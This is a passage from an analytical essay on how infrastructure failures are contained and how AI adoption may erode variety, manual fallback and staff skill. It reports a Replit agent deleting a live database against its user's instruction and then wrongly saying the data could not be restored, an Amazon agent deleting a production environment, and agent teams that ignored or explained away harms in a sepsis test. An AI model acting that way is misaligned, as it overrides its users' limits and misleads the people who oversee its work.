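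The Ukrainian power companies switched to manual operation after the hack. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that power was back in less than six hours in most places. The companies hit hardest then ran their networks by hand for months because they could not trust their computers.

The systems' age did not prevent this attack. E-ISAC and SANS think the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated their networks enough for someone to open breakers remotely. But people could still work the same breakers by hand, which limited how long the failure lasted. The attack was also a fairly easy test, because the national grid stayed up, the weather was mild, and E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

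Variety did not stop the attackers either, because they prepared for each of the three companies' different control systems. This preparation probably made the attack slower and more expensive, which may be one reason it was no larger. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour with malicious software that could issue commands in four industrial protocols. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can adapt to each new product. If AI makes it quicker to learn an unfamiliar control system, variety will protect less against attacks but just as much against accidents.

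### The price of keeping old equipment

Old equipment is a barrier to attackers only while they cannot reach it. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many industrial devices still use, cannot check who sent a command. A controller that uses only Modbus is safe in a locked building with no outside connection, but if the owner connects it to a network to collect its readings, it will carry out commands from anyone who gets into that network. Its manufacturer may also have stopped fixing flaws years ago.

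The people who understand old systems retire. In 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's unemployment system could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. In August 2025 a flight-data system that United Airlines has used since the 1970s failed, delaying about a third of the airline's flights.

So an owner has good reasons to modernise, and it would be odd to advise a utility to keep obsolete controllers for the sake of the national grid. But the company gets the benefits of modernising, while any loss of variety mostly harms everyone else. Other kinds of hardening have the same incentive problem.

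### Fewer suppliers and copied designs

This barrier is weakening in several places. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than 60% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025. Many companies that once had separate server rooms now share a supplier, often without knowing it, because the software they buy runs on the same clouds. In September 2025, a cyberattack on check-in software made by Collins Aerospace disrupted several European airports on the same weekend, and Brussels Airport went back to checking passengers in by hand.

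A company may still have fewer outages after moving to a large cloud provider, which probably has better engineers than the company could hire. But the company's outages now coincide with those of other companies. Cloud providers restore some of the lost separation by deliberately dividing their systems into regions.

In Virginia in July 2026, many data centres disconnected from the grid at the same time, which shows how standard designs can remove variety from physical equipment. Savalia's article in POWER contrasts this with ordinary grid protection, where engineers set relays to different delays and ranges so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait. Data centres have thousands of nearly identical devices whose responses are not staggered in this way. Deliberately varying their settings would restore some variety cheaply, since nobody would have to buy different equipment.

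### The same AI model in many companies

AI could create a monoculture of decisions even where the equipment differs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own staff or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, so each firm does better by using it. But when both use it, the overall quality of their hires can fall, because the second firm to choose repeats mistakes that its own staff would sometimes have corrected.

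Electricity forecasts show how mixed systems might limit infrastructure failures. Suppose five neighbouring grid companies each expect 10,000 megawatts of demand, with a typical error of 3%, or 300 megawatts. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error for all five together is 300 × √5, or about 670 megawatts. If all five use the same model and it makes the same error everywhere, the total is 1,500 megawatts, and no neighbour has power to spare when one runs short.

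A better model could outweigh this. If the shared model's typical error were 1%, the total would be 500 megawatts even if every error were shared, less than with five separate forecasts. But the typical error is a poor measure of rare, large mistakes, which are the ones that could cause a blackout.

Later tests suggest that AI systems bought from different companies do not fail independently. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random mistakes would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues found that commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text failed on the same cases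 more often than chance would predict. None of these tests involved running infrastructure, where models may have different data and narrower tasks.

Companies that rely on the same model can also lose access to it at the same time. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls made Anthropic's Fable model unavailable for a time in 2026.

### When replacing old software becomes cheap

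Much old software survives because rewriting it has been slow, expensive and risky. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much faster and cheaper rewrite. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model, but the finished program is public and in use.

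At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and at least two others looked for mistakes. Sumner merged the result only when it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has since fixed.

A utility could not repeat this so easily. Few old control programs have such thorough tests, some depend on hardware that nobody makes any more, and safety certification would still take time. But billing, scheduling and maintenance software has fewer of these obstacles, and replacing it could remove old flaws and the need to find COBOL programmers.

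Using AI to translate old software could also make different companies' software more alike. Most of Bun's 19 new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step never ran. If one AI model translated the software of a hundred companies, it might make the same mistake in many of them, and the old programs, which would have failed in different ways, would be gone.

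Cheap rewriting could also create variety rather than remove it. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks Bun could now be rewritten in almost any language within "a week or two". For NATS's flight-plan software, cheap rewriting could remove cost as the main obstacle to a backup that uses different code. If a second program cost as much as rewriting Bun did, it would cost very little compared with the 2023 failure, though NATS would still have to integrate and check it.

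A translation is a poor backup, however, because it can keep the original's errors. The Bun project deliberately kept the same structure and carried at least one old error into the new version. Translating the flight-plan software would have removed some kinds of crash but kept the faulty logic that confused Deauville with Devil's Lake. A backup would be more independent if a different AI model wrote it from the specification without seeing the original. Even then, the experiment by Knight and Leveson and the tests of language models suggest that the two versions would share some errors.

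Companies would also have to keep both versions running, and most have little reason to. Bun's developers have made no further releases in Zig. When Willison (2026) examined Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in July, it already included the Rust version, which was running on millions of devices.

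## Which protections depend on people, and what AI would change

Some of the protections that keep failures bounded depend on people much more than others do, so AI adoption will affect them differently. The last column of this table gives likely effects, most of which nobody has measured.

| Protection | Who or what acts | How fast | Person needed at the time? | Relies on slow change? | Likely effect of AI |
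|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays and automatic load shedding | Devices in substations | Within about a second | No | No | Small; AI could help engineers choose settings |
| Staged rollout and rollback | Release software and engineers | Minutes to days | Sometimes | Partly, because each stage takes time | Faster detection of faults, but more changes to check |
| Manual voltage control | Control-room staff | Minutes | Yes | No | Automatic control would act sooner |
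| Manual load orders | Control-room staff | Minutes | Yes | No | Earlier warning, but less practice |
| Black start | Staff at many sites | Hours | Yes | No | Better plans, though AI may be unreachable in a blackout |
| Working by hand | Field crews and clerks | Hours to months | Yes | Partly, because manual controls have to survive | Companies may stop keeping the staff and equipment |
| Repairs | Repair crews | Days to weeks | Yes | No | Earlier warning of faults; little change to the physical work |
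| Incident inquiries and new rules | Investigators and regulators | Months to years | Yes | Partly, because lessons go out of date | Faster analysis, but AI decisions may be hard to reconstruct |
| Safety certification | Engineers and regulators | Years, before use | Yes | Yes | Pressure to speed it up, and more AI outside its scope |
| Old and mixed equipment | Nothing has to act | Always present | No | Yes | Cheaper replacement could remove it |

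Automatic devices largely determine how far a fast cascade spreads. How long the failure lasts depends largely on the people who restart the system, repair what broke and work by hand in the meantime. People can also limit how far a slower failure spreads, as staff in Texas did in 2021 by ordering cuts in load. Failures have been kept short more reliably than they have been kept small, and keeping them short depends on having enough people who know the work.

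### Ironies of automation

Engineers usually automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to staff. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that staff then face the hardest situations with the least practice. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Part of the problem is physical skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something is already wrong.

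Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills. If 8% of a control room's staff leave each year and their replacements train only with AI, then after nine years more than half of the staff will never have worked without it.

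Staff who control a process by hand also know its current state. Bainbridge describes people arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act without that preparation.

People find it hard to protect a system that they monitor but don't control. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so engineers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff did not notice that their alarms had failed. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

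Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary for failures that develop within seconds. Load shedding is one such response. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their staff rarely have to step in.

### Improvisation in the control room

In the 1990s many governments broke up electricity and telephone monopolies, so control-room staff had to coordinate with companies that had competing interests. *Systems that Should Have Failed* (de Bruijne and van Eeten, 2007) examines how California's main grid operator and the mobile-phone company KPN Mobile coped. It draws on field studies of several infrastructures, with more than 130 interviews and extensive observation in control rooms.

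Service mostly did not become less reliable, although both normal accident theory and the research on high-reliability organisations implied that it would. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the grid operator declared emergencies on 125 days but had rolling blackouts on only eight, for 27 hours in total. KPN Mobile's customer numbers increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2001, while incidents that affected customers rose by only 50%.

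De Bruijne and van Eeten credit improvisation by staff. The old procedures assumed complete information and central authority, which staff no longer had, so they relied on experience, tried things out on the live system and made informal deals with other companies. Firms that avoided committing to reliability in advance often cooperated once a large failure was imminent. The researchers conclude that staff need to learn when not to follow a procedure.

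This calls for caution. California's grid had more overloaded lines and rule violations than before, and the researchers say it was operating "closer to the edge". Two organisations that got through a difficult period can't show how often improvisation fails. Departing from procedure can also cause an outage, as it did at Optus in 2025.

Still, if the researchers are right, some of the protection comes from knowledge that isn't in any manual. Staff learn during ordinary shifts whom to call and what another company can do at short notice. An AI system that took over routine coordination would save them time, but it would also remove many of their chances to learn this.

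### Does working with AI make people less able to work without it?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

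The doctors may have lost skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives other possible explanations. The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of growths found per procedure did not clearly fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last figure did not differ significantly from their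 first.

This finding is reassuring, but AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI assistance weakens an established skill.

Experiments give clearer evidence that AI can interfere with practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues randomly gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of the two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked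 for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last difference may reflect existing differences between them.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody was paid more for correct answers. A power engineer has much stronger reasons to keep trying. The experiment is more relevant to how trainees learn than to whether experienced staff forget.

People can also perform badly without losing any skill. In an experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants chose moves with advice from an AI system whose quality suddenly dropped. Their rate of good final choices fell from about 70% to 21%, then recovered only to 33%. The quality of the choices they made before seeing the advice hardly changed. They still knew as much as before but gave up good choices to follow the AI's bad advice. The same could happen to fully trained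 control room staff on the day a new system arrives.

The amount of automation also matters. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people doing a simulated air traffic control task had to step in when the automation failed to separate two aircraft. Those who had been working with less automation resolved the conflict faster.

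A 2014 study of airline pilots supports half of Bainbridge's argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If control rooms are similar, staff may still remember how to give a load order but be slower to notice that they need to.

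### What AI does in grid control rooms

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast, plan and advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use in Texas. One forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other looks for unusual market prices. ERCOT saw real-time advice to staff as a possible next step. It thought language models were not reliable enough for critical work without expert oversight, partly because they had been trained on little power-system data and did not adapt well to physical laws. Models have improved greatly since then.

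PJM works with Google on a tool that checks applications to connect new power stations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), Aftab Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, lists other possible uses of AI, including planning outages, assessing transformers and training staff. Khan says PJM is not considering autonomous operation of the grid and that its staff's discretion is "more important than ever".

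Other tools are closer to the live grid. EPRI (2026) offers a language-model system that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. EPRI promises faster decisions, but a developer's own list of benefits is weak evidence that staff make better decisions. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI to support control-room staff in real time.

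Regulators have begun to worry about reliance on such tools. New York's audit of AI at its utilities warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive (2026). An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

It would be harder to learn from incidents if AI systems left no usable record of their decisions. Investigators of the Iberian blackout could work out which plants disconnected, when and at what voltage, and they still needed almost 11 months to finish their report. If an AI system had scheduled the power stations and left no usable record, they would have found it much harder to say what to change. The model might also have been replaced by the time the report came out.

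### AI and outages at Amazon

Software companies have gone further and let AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, change live systems. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

In a more disputed case in December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the tool was unavailable for 13 hours. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, the newspaper reported that staff gave such agents the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally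 would have.

Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about it. The two accounts are largely compatible. A person with excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have first considered whether that was wise. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

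In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. According to Fortune (2026), an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone removed the reference to AI before managers met to discuss the note. A senior executive wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

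Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also admitted that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have, and denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Even by Amazon's account, AI advice contributed to an outage because a person acted on it. The internal note suggests a wider pattern, but it is a draft that lists AI among several factors, so it can't show how much AI contributed. Counting incidents wouldn't be enough either, because if AI lets engineers make twice as many changes, incidents could double even though each change is as safe as before.

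Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. These are employees' impressions, but they point to a risk that has little to do with the quality of AI. A company may cut staff because it expects AI to reduce the work, before it knows whether it will.

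### When a team of agents has no one in charge of safety

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

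Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The program's final test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone comes to $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Good results on one task, or from an agent working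 alone, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

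Reviews by other agents did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped with several models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably, though for one model it closed only part of the gap on the news task.

Everyone on an aircraft carrier's deck is responsible for stopping a dangerous operation. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly told every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Sailors also have constant training and clear roles, so telling them they are responsible may be only a small part of what works on a carrier.

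The experiment used only Anthropic's models and a deliberate conflict between goals, and none of the tasks involved running infrastructure. But it suggests that adding agents to check one another is a poor substitute for a person or agent with clear responsibility. It also shows why agents' permissions are hard to get right, since the agents in these teams did too little outside their assigned tasks, whereas Kiro did more than its users expected.

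### Where more automation would help

Some control-room tasks already need to be done faster than people can do them, such as connecting Spain's shunt reactors in 2025. Automatic switching could have started within seconds, and it would not need AI, since an ordinary controller can connect a reactor when the voltage crosses a threshold. However, AI might help coordinate many such devices.

AI could also help engineers find the cause of a failure faster. In Britain's 2023 air traffic control failure, an AI system that could read the software and its logs might have found the flight plan responsible much sooner than the engineers did. Better forecasts would give staff more time to start power stations or arrange imports before an emergency begins.

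Beginners may gain the most from AI. In the Norwegian trial, it helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) states that experienced grid staff have little time to mentor newcomers, and proposes an AI assistant that helps trainees run simulations. Using AI this way would give trainees more practice instead of less.

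Automation can also be worth having even if it makes staff worse at handling emergencies. Suppose a control room faces 20 emergencies a year and mishandles 1% of them, or one every five years. If automation then deals with 18 of the 20, and lack of practice raises the staff's failure rate to 5%, they mishandle one every ten years, half as often as before. Their failure rate would have to reach 10% to cancel the gain.

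This comparison assumes that the automation handles its 18 cases perfectly and that all emergencies are equally serious. But the two left for staff are likely to be the unusual ones, which may also be the largest. If failures in those cases do five times as much damage on average as failures did before, the total harm is 2.5 times what it was, even with half as many failures. Automation could therefore improve a company's ordinary reliability figures while making the heavy tail of rare, large failures worse.

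### Advice, replacement and the way back

The risk depends on how a company uses AI. When AI only advises, staff still do the work and can reject a bad suggestion, at least if they form their own view first. The main danger is that they stop forming their own view first, as in the experiment with worsening advice.

Replacing a person makes the most sense when the task is well defined and people are too slow at it, as with switching reactors. The company then needs to know what happens when conditions fall outside those the system was designed for, as they did for Spain's load shedding.

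The greatest danger comes when a company can no longer operate without AI, for example because it has laid off the staff who knew the work, removed the manual controls or let the instructions go out of date. Switching off the AI may take a minute, but hiring and training a replacement crew can take years. Ukraine's power companies still had crews and manual controls to fall back on when a cyberattack cut power in 2015.

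A company can lose this ability without deciding to. Each retirement or removed switch saves money and seems harmless while the AI works. The harm appears only in a rare emergency, and customers would bear much of it, so the company has less incentive to prevent it.

### Keeping the fallback real

Regulators in other fields already make staff practise. To keep an active licence, control-room staff at US nuclear plants must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and they train regularly on simulators. Each shift must also have a minimum number of licensed staff. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator tells airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand and check what the automation is doing.

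Bainbridge suggested letting staff control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that isn't practical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. De Bruijne and van Eeten similarly recommend exercises that resemble the surprises staff will face. The 747 study found that the pilots' thinking had suffered more than their flying, which supports this emphasis on problem-solving.

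The design of an AI assistant could also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of their thinking to a language model when they received feedback on how they were using it. A control-room assistant could prompt staff for their diagnosis before showing its own, though this would take time that they may not have in an emergency.

Companies also need to test whether they can run without the automation. North American rules already require grid operators to test the move to a backup control centre every year and to run from it for at least two hours. A similar rule could require staff to practise working without their AI tools, with the first drills held at quiet times. Six crews each doing this once a month would complete 72 drills a year. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 4% with 95% confidence, provided the drills were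 as hard as a real emergency.

The evidence that these safeguards work is mostly indirect. Forsmark's staff restored power by hand, but where companies had not practised the whole task, as in Facebook's outage and Spain's restart, the fallback often worked less well than expected. No grid company has run a trial comparing crews that practise without AI with crews that don't. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run on a simulator, and would be more useful while companies still have staff who learned the work without AI.
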